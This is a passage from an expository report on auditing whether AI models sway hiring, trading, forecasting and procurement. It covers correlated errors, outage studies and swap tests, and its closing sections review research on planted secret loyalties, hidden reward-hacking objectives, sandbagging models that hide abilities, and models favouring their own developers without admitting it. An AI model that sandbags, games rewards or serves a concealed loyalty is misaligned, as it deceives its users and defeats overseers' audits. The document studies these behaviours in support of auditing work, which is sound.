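It would also help to know which employers share a tool. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in the New York audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted of HireVue's hiring tools, and thought the results probably came from the same underlying analyses. But a vendor's name does not identify the language model its product uses, and two vendors may use the same one.

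### How often different models make the same mistakes

Employers using different vendors may still reject the same people if the vendors' models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity using two public sets of test results and its own CV-screening task. For the multiple-choice tests, it counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

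| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had built them, so employers that all choose the best available models may get less variety than one would expect from the number of vendors.

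For the CV task, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated a quarter of these pairs themselves and subtracted their ratings from each model's. The resulting differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. In Xu, Wu and colleagues' simulated auctions, agents on different models had shown almost no correlation. This contrast is plausible, since models may judge CVs by similar standards but have no shared standard for the right bid. The 0.65 is probably too high, though, because subtracting the same human rating from two models' scores puts any error in that rating into both.

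Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers, the share of applicants who got no interview depended heavily on how the employers ranked them:

| Ranking method | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| All employers use one model | 75% |
| Each employer uses a model picked at random | about 20% |
| Each employer ranks at random | 0.3% |

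The first figure follows from the set-up, because employers with the same ranking interview the same quarter of applicants. The second is more informative, because the models differed and still left out a fifth of the applicants. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job.

A second simulation added a limit on hiring. Sixty applicants competed for 30 jobs, and each applicant could accept only one. The applicants whom the researchers rated strongest were less likely to find work when all employers used the same model than when employers used different models. But successful applicants were more likely to get a job they wanted, because an applicant whom one employer liked had offers from many. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired when all employers used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when employers ranked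 applicants at random.

Employers did best when each used the latest model from a different developer. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models would be, but the models were also more accurate.

### Models that prefer their own writing

A shared model can also favour people for using it. Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 CVs written before language models were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each one from the rest of the CV. A model then compared its own summary with the human-written one and picked the one it judged stronger.

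After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other signs of quality, the larger models still preferred their own summaries to human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Smaller models had weaker preferences. The models often chose their own summary even when human judges thought the human-written one was better.

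Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When quality was measured by human judgements, none of these preferences was statistically significant.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers had models shortlist four of ten CVs. Five had human-written summaries, and the other five were for the same people but had summaries written by the model. Across 24 occupations, CVs with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The effect on final hires would probably be smaller at an employer that also weighs interviews and references.

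Two simple changes reduced the bias. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote a summary reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Letting two small models vote alongside the large one reduced it to between 23 and 30 points for all three models tested. But the small models may be worse at recognising good applicants, so an employer would also need to check the quality of the shortlist.

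An employer could check its own records for signs that its screening tool favors AI-written applications. It could use the method that Liang and colleagues applied to peer reviews to estimate the AI-written share of all applications and of the shortlist. If those shares were 40% and 70%, the tool would be worth investigating, although people who use AI might also be stronger candidates.

### Does it matter if everyone uses the same model?

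The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors argue that employers who share a screening tool can all reject the same people, much as banks that share a model can all refuse the same good borrower. A human might never read those people's applications.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs matters more than the number of algorithms. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work whether or not employers share a ranking, because an employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on the list. With three applicants, two jobs and random rankings, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless either way.

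They also doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that a whole social group will be excluded. A shared algorithm would increase that risk if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group. If none were, separate algorithms could be riskier, because people can be rejected by every employer without any employer ranking them last. A single ranking might also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

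The reply holds only if the number of jobs is roughly fixed and an interview has little value unless it leads to a job. Creel puts more weight on human consideration. The reply also fails where employers hire everyone above a fixed score, because a shared mistake then reduces the number of people who find work.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, employers with separate, imperfect estimates of 1,000 applicants hired better people than employers that shared one estimate of the same accuracy. Separate judgements also led to more exploration. If employers share a model that underrates a good candidate, that candidate may never get the job that would prove the model wrong, but an employer with a different model might hire them. Over 200 rounds of simulated hiring, employers that started with different information chose better workers and learned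 more about who was good.

A shared tool that averaged all the separate estimates was even better at choosing workers, but building one could mean collecting every employer's data and opinions. The advantage of separate models would also shrink if their errors were as closely correlated as Kim and colleagues found.

The fixed number of jobs does little to reassure Calder, because the model's preference would still affect who becomes a purchasing manager or a food inspector. But if one model screens applicants for 41 companies, an investigator who finds a slant in it has learned something about all of them.

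### When an AI agent is the recruiter

Some AI agents now recruit people themselves. Fortune (2026) describes a café where Andon Labs' lead agent advertised for a barista, sorted the CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. Fortune also reports that the agent Luna hired two full-time workers at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, while Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* says Luna hired three employees. Moneywise quotes one of them as saying, "I mean, an AI hired me." His payroll record would not show this, because Andon Labs is the formal employer.

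RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for errands and other tasks. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that workers receive cryptocurrency and that nearly 600,000 people had signed up. But *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found only 303 publicly listed tasks on 20 February.

The site's own records don't reliably show who is hiring. Of the 303 tasks, 99 were posted through software connections, but the field for the type of poster read "human" for 300 tasks, including all 99. The connection is better evidence than the label, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can post through software and an agent can use an ordinary web browser. It is also unclear who owes the worker money. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the contract must belong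 to the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform.

Other employment records have similar gaps:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and tax filings | The legal employer, the worker and the pay | Who or what chose the worker |
| State wage records | Each worker's employer, quarter by quarter | Rejected applicants |
| Recruitment software | Applications, scores and shortlists | Often the model behind the scores |
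| Job-platform logs | The account, the task, the price and the type of connection | Whether a person or an agent made the decision |

Wage records could still be useful for screening. An investigator could count how many of the sensor maker's former employees joined the 41 food companies before and after those companies adopted the model, and compare the change with the change at similar companies. To find out whom the model had rejected, the investigator would need the recruitment files, but US federal rules generally require private employers to keep job applications for only a year.

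Small payments are harder to trace. US businesses generally have to report payments to a contractor once they reach $2,000 in a year, up from $600 before 2026. At RentAHuman's median price of $25, an agent's owner could pay the same person for 79 tasks in a year without reaching that threshold.

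## Measuring whether AI advice changed decisions

Comparing companies' hires, bids or lobbying positions before and after they adopt a model may show that their decisions now match its advice, but not whether the advice caused the match. Suppose a manufacturer releases a cheaper temperature sensor. Calder's model recommends it based on reviews in the trade press, but Calder's manager reads the same press and would have bought the sensor anyway. The purchase record would look the same if the manager had never heard of the sensor and had followed the model's advice.

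To measure the effect of the advice, an investigator needs to know what Calder would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Ideally, an experiment would randomly choose which companies get advice. Few companies would agree to that, so researchers look for natural experiments, outside events that change AI use for reasons unrelated to the outcome they are studying. When a data centre loses power, for example, thousands of people lose access to the model at once, while the news and prices they were responding to stay the same. If their decisions change during the outage and change back afterwards, the decisions probably depended on the model.

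### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Share trading suits this method because order records are timed to a fraction of a second. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that the volume of US share trading fell significantly when ChatGPT was down, by about 10% of average volume. They used eight major outages between February and August 2023, each lasting between 18 minutes and four hours, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The outages came on different days and at different times, and the researchers checked the news for other services that failed at the same time.

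Trading volume fell markedly only about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. If programs had been passing ChatGPT's instructions straight to the market, trading would have fallen in the first minute. The delay suggests that people were using ChatGPT to read and analyse information, and kept trading for a while on what they had already learned. The effect was also stronger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors had new documents to read.

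Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied retail investors (members of the public who trade for themselves) during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each share, the study compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. For example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 on 20 March 2023 and stayed down until after the market closed. The comparison uses the same part of the afternoon on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, and leaves out 15 March because ChatGPT also had an outage that day. This method controls for fixed differences between companies and the usual pattern of trading during the day. Retail volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of retail trades was 6.3% lower.

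The result barely changed when the analysis excluded days on which a company had news, or outages that coincided with major economic announcements. OpenAI reported causes for 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and a power failure, and none was related to the stock market.

A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none, in this case by dating each outage a day earlier than it happened. The placebo effects were not statistically significant, but they were in the same direction as the real ones and not much weaker. Their t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) were −1.34 and −1.64, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. The study has 1.56 million observations, but they come from only 21 outages, so the estimate of 5.6% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%.

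A fall in trading volume is also weak evidence of which way the advice pushed people. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a more direct test, comparing trades with AI sentiment, a measure of how favourably AI tools rated a share. Retail trades began to follow AI sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and followed it less closely during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had followed it for years before ChatGPT existed. The researchers think short sellers had earlier machine-learning tools, but short sellers might also have reached the same view as the AI tools by reading the same news. The weaker match during outages makes that second explanation much less likely for retail investors.

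Researchers disagree about whether the advice helped. Cheng and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made trading better informed. Xiaoxue He finds that prices tended to recover after retail investors sold, and concludes that ChatGPT made them overreact together. Share prices also moved less in step during outages, when the strongest common pattern explained 11% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17% at normal times. Both accounts could be partly right. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents an economic model in which AI brings better information into the market but also makes traders' errors more alike. As AI use spreads in the model, prices become more accurate up to a point, then less accurate.

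### Software that AI helped to build

An outage affects only people who need the model at that moment. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) used a new registry of 5,868 AI service failures at 30 providers to separate dependence on a model at the moment of use from earlier help, among automated traders on Ethereum. Ethereum's public ledger records when a trader releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade.

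An eight-hour disruption to AI coding services cut the number of traders releasing new programs to 67% of the usual level that day. The number was 82% of usual the next day and 66% the day after, then rebounded to 123% on the fourth day. Over the four days, there were about 15% fewer releases than usual. Programs already in use were barely affected, with one common type of automated trade continuing at 99% of its usual rate. The same traders also kept releasing software unrelated to trading, so a general network fault is an unlikely explanation.

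An auditor who watched only the trades would have concluded that these traders did not depend on AI, although AI had probably helped write many of their programs. Calder could produce the same misleading result, because an outage will not change what the company buys once the model has written a specification into a three-year contract. The rebound also suggests that traders had postponed much of the missing work. Some of the share trades that disappeared during ChatGPT outages may likewise have taken place later.

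### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban removes access for longer. On 31 March 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the country's data-protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, and restored it on 28 April. The ban was unexpected, and the reason for it was unrelated to finance.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study analysts, who forecast companies' profits. They compared analysts based in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. Events at a company would affect both groups, but only the Italian group had lost ChatGPT. The sample had 177 analysts and 112 companies, and the researchers identified each analyst's location from the country code of their office telephone number. During the ban, the Italian group's likelihood of issuing any forecast for a company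 in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign group's.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), used measures of AI-written text to confirm that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The outage studies had to assume such a drop. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing, as expected if losing ChatGPT was the cause. Forecasts also became less accurate.

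People could get round the ban with software that hid their location, and Bertomeu and colleagues cite research that found programmers' output recovering within days. The effect of losing ChatGPT completely may therefore be larger than the measured effect. However, a four-week ban is more likely than a two-hour outage to overlap with unrelated events that could affect the results, such as Italy's public holiday on 25 April, which most other countries do not share.

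A related finding was that Italian companies more exposed to AI lost about 9% of their value during the ban. The researchers ran a placebo test to check whether those companies simply suffered more from any bad news about Italy. The more exposed companies did not lose more value than others when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country in August 2022.

### Inferring AI use from a fund's trades

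Some investigators cannot wait for an outage or do not know who uses AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a hedge fund relies on AI from its quarterly shareholdings alone. The researchers gave ChatGPT the transcripts of companies' calls with investors, asked it 14 questions about each company, such as whether the company expected its revenue to change, and converted each answer to a score from −1 to 1.

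For every fund and quarter, the researchers then tried to predict which holdings the fund would increase or reduce. One prediction used five ordinary facts, including a company's size, its recent return and changes in analysts' recommendations. The other used the same facts plus the 14 ChatGPT scores. The fund's reliance on AI is the improvement in the prediction:

reliance = *R*²<sub>with AI</sub> − *R*²<sub>without AI</sub>,

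where *R*² is the share of the variation in the fund's trades that a prediction explains.

Adding any 14 numbers, even random ones, will improve the fit a little by luck. The researchers therefore used an *F*-test, which allows for the number of shares a fund holds:

*F* = (reliance / 14) / ((1 − *R*²<sub>with AI</sub>) / (*n* − 20)),

where *n* is the number of shares. Suppose the scores raise *R*² from 0.10 to 0.25. For a fund with 200 shares, *F* is about 2.6, which passes the strict 1% test that the researchers used. For a fund with 100 shares it is only about 1.1, which does not pass, because 14 random numbers would have raised *R*² by about 0.13 on average.

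About 3% of funds passed the test before ChatGPT-like tools were available. The researchers expected 1% to pass by chance and attributed the other 2% to strategies that happened to resemble ChatGPT's answers. After subtracting those, they estimated that 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI by the end of 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. They also surveyed fund managers, and those who reported using AI tended to have higher reliance scores.

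The estimate for 2022 is questionable because ChatGPT opened to the public only on 30 November of that year, though developers could use an earlier version of the underlying model from March. Inflation and interest rates were also rising fast, which may have led funds to pay more attention to what companies told investors. A false-positive rate measured in earlier years would not account for that change. Funds with their own AI tools could also pass the test without using ChatGPT.

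### Forecasting errors and the crowd

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether AI had changed people's judgement on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. It first measured how similar three models were: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

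Recent text in the models' training data may have contained some of the answers. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely affected, because all three models had been right and extremely confident. Excluding those questions raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise", and compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This conclusion is too strong because both errors are measured against the same outcome, so an event that surprises both forecasters makes them wrong in the same direction. If two people each picked a random number between 40% and 60% for every question, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99 even though their forecasts were unrelated. A fairer baseline would be the correlation between each model's errors and those of the human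 crowd on the same questions.

The next part of the study looked for an effect on people. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. For each question, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 and its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd did tend to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd was also learning from events, and so were the models. Spiro separated the two with a regression:

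shift = *a* + *b* × (outcome − old forecast) + *c* × (model's forecast − old forecast).

The first bracket captures movement towards the actual outcome, and the second captures movement towards the models' forecast. The estimates were −0.015 for *a*, 0.061 for *b* and 0.023 for *c*. Suppose the crowd had put an event at 40%, the models put it at 70%, and it later happened. The predicted shift is −0.015 + 0.061 × 0.6 + 0.023 × 0.3, or about 3 percentage points upwards, of which 0.7 of a point is movement towards the models' forecast.

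The estimated influence of the truth was statistically significant, but that of the models was not (*p* = 0.36). If the models had no influence, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 36% of the time.

This does not establish that the models had no influence. If the true effect were 0.023, the size the study found, a study this large would detect it only 23% of the time. The effect would have to be nearly three times as large, at 0.063, to be detected 80% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible with no influence and also with an influence stronger than the estimated influence of the truth. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would settle the matter, but the study's standard error implies that 80% power would require about 1,300.

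Another problem, which more questions would not solve, is that the regression measures the influence of advice the forecasters never received. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so nobody could have consulted it in the winter of 2022–23. Metaculus users also forecast much better than the models tested, so they had little reason to defer to them.

The last part of the study shows that people's forecasts can resemble a model's without the model having influenced them. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25.0 percentage points on average, and the models did so by 24.9. Across five subjects, the crowd's biases and the models' had a correlation of 0.87. The crowd could not have learned its bias from the models, so the models probably learned it from people. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, but with only five subjects, that change could easily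 be due to chance.

All three models are now old. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented trading situations and calculated a simple residual correlation, removing only each model's response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, as Kim and colleagues also found, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. When simulated traders all read the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in a market without AI.

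The link with capability is less certain than it looks because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. The calculation also did not remove the models' responses to other public facts, such as recent price trends. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that newer models make more independent mistakes than the ones Spiro tested.

### Recording the advice in advance

Spiro had to reconstruct the models' advice years later. An auditor could avoid this by recording it as it is given:

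1. Each week, ask the model the questions its clients ask, in several wordings, and store the answers with the date and the model's version.
2. Before looking at anyone's decisions, write down what the evidence alone would recommend. Experienced buyers who have not seen the model's advice could provide this benchmark.
3. Pick out the cases where the advice and the benchmark differ.
4. Wait until the advice changes or disappears because of a new version, an outage or a ban.
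5. Compare what the model's users decided before and after with what similar companies that don't use it decided, then repeat the comparison with false dates as a placebo test.

The third step matters most, because when the evidence and the advice both support a decision, either could have caused it. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) gives an example of distinctive advice. Researchers tracking chatbots' recommendations over time found that a version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia. A broad index fund would hold much less. If a chatbot's users also held 19% in Nvidia, and cut their holdings when a new version recommended less, the advice would be the most likely cause.

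Suppose a new version of Calder's model stops recommending the sensor maker. The auditor looks only at purchases for which the old version recommended that maker and the benchmark favoured a rival:

| Share of these purchases that went to the sensor maker | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use the model | 60% | 40% |
| Similar companies that do not | 35% | 33% |

The share fell by 20 percentage points among users and by 2 among the others, which leaves 18 points as the estimated effect of the advice. Spiro's regression can do the same job when the evidence varies from case to case:

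decision = *a* + *b* × evidence + *c* × advice + *d* × (advice × outage),

where "outage" is 1 when the model is unavailable and 0 otherwise. If people follow the model, *c* will be positive and *d* negative.

For slow decisions, a new version is far more useful than an outage. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor needs about 130 purchases under each version. If the 41 companies each make one suitable purchase a month, that takes just over three months on either side of the change. On average, only half a purchase would fall within a two-hour outage, and the manager would probably delay it until service returned. The test would be stronger if the developer gave the new version to a random half of its customers first, because the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance.

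### What can go wrong

When one AI provider fails, users can switch to another, and neither Xiaoxue He nor Wu could observe how many did. Switching makes AI look less influential than it is, especially if the backup gives the same advice. In the study described by ThinkAdvisor, the portfolios recommended by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast seemed to become more concentrated over time, much as ChatGPT's did. An investor who switched between these models might therefore make nearly the same investments.

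One answer is to study several providers together. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, examines outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of use, according to LeCompte (2026). But the more providers an auditor includes, the harder it is to find a period without disruptions for comparison. In Wu's registry, at least one of 17 model developers had a significant disruption in 2,215 of 15,600 hours, or about one hour in seven.

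Private models are harder to study. A company that runs a model on its own computers does not report outages to the public, and it can delay updates indefinitely. Even with a public model, the operator may give Calder's staff a version with instructions that the auditor's account lacks. The advance record would then differ from the advice Calder received. Without cooperation from the operator or the company, the auditor might find no effect because the record was wrong.

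A clear effect on decisions would not establish a motive. Accountants would get less done if their spreadsheets failed, even though spreadsheets have no goals. Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds with high reliance on AI earned 1.8% to 3.5% more a year than those with low reliance, which is reason enough to rely on it. In the Calder example, the 18-point difference would establish that the model had moved business to the sensor maker, but not why. The auditor would have to test the model itself to find out.

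## Testing the AI system for a hidden interest

An auditor who can question Calder's model directly has an advantage over one who has only purchase records, because they can change a single fact and see whether the answer changes. In a swap test, the auditor gives an AI system the same case with only a name changed, much as researchers change the names on matched CVs.

### How a swap test works

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 tenders for temperature sensors, each with two bids, and assigns the names of suppliers A and B to the bids at random. A will have the better bid about half the time, so a tool that ignores names should pick A about 500 times. Chance will move the count a little, and the standard error gives the typical size of that movement:

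√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16.

If the tool picks A 540 times, the count is 40 / 16 = 2.5 standard errors from 500. A neutral tool's count would be at least that far from 500, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time.

The auditor also has to randomise the order of the bids. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position strongly affected what AI shopping agents chose, and that the effect differed between models. If A's bid always came first, a tool that favoured the first bid would seem to favour A.

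Running each tender twice, with the names swapped the second time, makes the test more sensitive. A tool that ignores names should usually pick the same bid both times. Suppose the tool being tested does this in 900 of 1,000 tenders, but picks whichever bid has A's name in 70 and whichever has B's name in 30. If names made no difference, those 100 tenders would split about evenly, with a standard error of 5, so 70 is four standard errors above the expected 50. With only one run per tender, A would have won about 520 of the 1,000, which could easily be due to chance.

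With enough tenders, even a trivial preference becomes statistically significant, so the auditor should also measure its size. The auditor can, for example, raise A's price until the tool picks each supplier equally often. If that happens when A charges 3% more for an otherwise identical bid, the preference for A is worth $6,000 on a $200,000 contract. Some of that preference may be reasonable, because a supplier's name can be evidence of its reliability. Giving both suppliers the same delivery record and test results in the tender file removes much of that justification.

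### Correcting for many names

An auditor who doesn't know which supplier a tool might favour has to test many names, and chance will produce some false flags. With 20 suppliers and a 5% false-positive rate per test, a neutral tool would produce at least one false flag about 64% of the time if the tests were independent.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false flag at 5% or less. It compares the strongest result with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first result that fails. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to keep the expected share of false flags at 5% or less. It compares the *k*th strongest result with *k* × 5% / 20 and flags every result down to the last one that passes.

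Here are the five strongest results from an invented test of 20 suppliers, each compared with a different rival in 1,000 tenders. The other 15 were unremarkable.

| Times the tool picked the supplier | Probability of a result this extreme by chance | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 546 | 0.4% | 0.26% | 0.50% |
| 544 | 0.6% | 0.28% | 0.75% |
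| 540 | 1.2% | 0.29% | 1.00% |
| 535 | 2.9% | 0.31% | 1.25% |

Holm's method flags only the first supplier, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three. Neither method flags the supplier with 540 picks, which looked suspicious when tested alone. A regulator looking for leads could use Benjamini–Hochberg, the more lenient method, then repeat the test on new tenders before acting on any flag.

### Do assistants favour known brands?

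In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) ran a swap test on four language models. The models ranked five product pages for each of 24 shopping questions, and the researchers changed only the names on one page. That page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, where 1 is the top, a gap of 0.44 places (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.69). The main experiment produced 38,400 rankings, but the researchers calculated this interval from the 24 questions, because repeating a question tells us little about how a model would answer a different one.

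The page's rank depended mostly on whether the brand was real. When the page carried another real brand's name, a famous name ranked no higher than an obscure one, but even an obscure name ranked above the invented one. Rewriting the page to make it clearer or more authoritative, without changing the facts, moved it by only 0.02 places.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that known brands dominated almost completely when products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared once quality differed. A swap test with identical bids may therefore exaggerate how much a name matters in real tenders. However, the effect does not always disappear when products differ, since Monaco and colleagues found it using five pages that described different products.

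Investment advice shows a similar tendency. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models tend to favour companies with high public exposure, and suggests that the training data contain too much about them. If so, the bias is unintended, but it could still favour an established sensor maker at Calder over a new competitor with better equipment.

### Do assistants favour their makers?

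*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour the companies that built them. In one test, a user considering investing in a named AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

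A model could have read that question as partly about the named company's prospects, so the researchers also asked whether any company would reach human-level general AI using language models, and mentioned one company only in passing. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers that favoured Anthropic.

In the test closest to procurement, coding agents graded answers labelled with different models' names, although one model had written all of them. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. A county that used such an agent to compare AI suppliers would need to hide the suppliers' names from it.

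In the investment test, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimates, so their stated reasoning was again a poor guide to whether they were biased. Many of the biases were small. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of developers.

This favouritism may depend on what a model has been told about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched the identity researchers had assigned them, even when that identity was false. An auditor therefore needs to test Calder's model with the instructions it runs under at Calder.

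Testing through a developer's programming interface (API) can also give misleading results. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to chatbots' public websites and to the matching APIs. For the same question, ChatGPT's two versions had only 12% of their cited websites in common, and Gemini's had 15%. The chatbots also often recommended different products when the researchers repeated a question.

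### Research on secret loyalties

Unlike a brand bias, which can arise by accident, a secret loyalty is one that someone deliberately plants and conceals. Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that the principal it serves could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two ways in which such loyalties vary. The situations that activate them range from a single narrow trigger to anything the model judges relevant. The actions they can produce range from one fixed response to whatever the model thinks would help the principal. The pattern at Calder covers storage, investment, bidding and lobbying, so a loyalty that explained all of it would have to be broad in both respects. Researchers have so far planted only narrow loyalties,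 and nobody has established whether broad ones are feasible.

Kwon and colleagues propose research in five directions:

- building models with known loyalties, so that researchers have something to study
- measuring how well existing defences work against them
- finding out which kinds of attack are practical
- checking whether the systems that monitor AI could themselves be compromised
- developing ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

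In July 2025, Grok 4, a deployed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the behavior was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had planted it, but a swap test could not have distinguished it from one.

Disclosure is also a matter of degree. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently downgraded its answers to some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page safety document, but users who hadn't read it would have seen a weaker answer with no explanation. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after a backlash and said it would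 make the safeguard visible.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a grading system without doing what its designers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the objective.

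Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

| Test | Runs in which one of the ten guesses was right |
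|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Average across tools on the hardest group of models | 22.2% |

Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the best tools that worked from the outside overall. One internal tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to report faults they did not have.

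Some of the hidden behaviours resembled favouritism. One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models when it used a tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation.

These percentages may not apply to current systems. The audited models were versions of Llama 3.3, which is far less capable than today's leading models, and the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A better investigator might find more, but a more capable model might be harder to audit. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in training.

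The investigator in *AuditBench* also knew that every model had something to find, so the test gives no false-positive rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, included three innocent models alongside two that hid some of their abilities during tests. The auditors first classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two that hid abilities and flagging all three innocent models. They classified two of the five correctly when they could also train the models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a warning against treating odd behaviour as proof of a hidden aim.

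*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning an AI system from the outside rarely exposed a planted secret loyalty, though it worked somewhat better when the auditor already knew whom the loyalty served.

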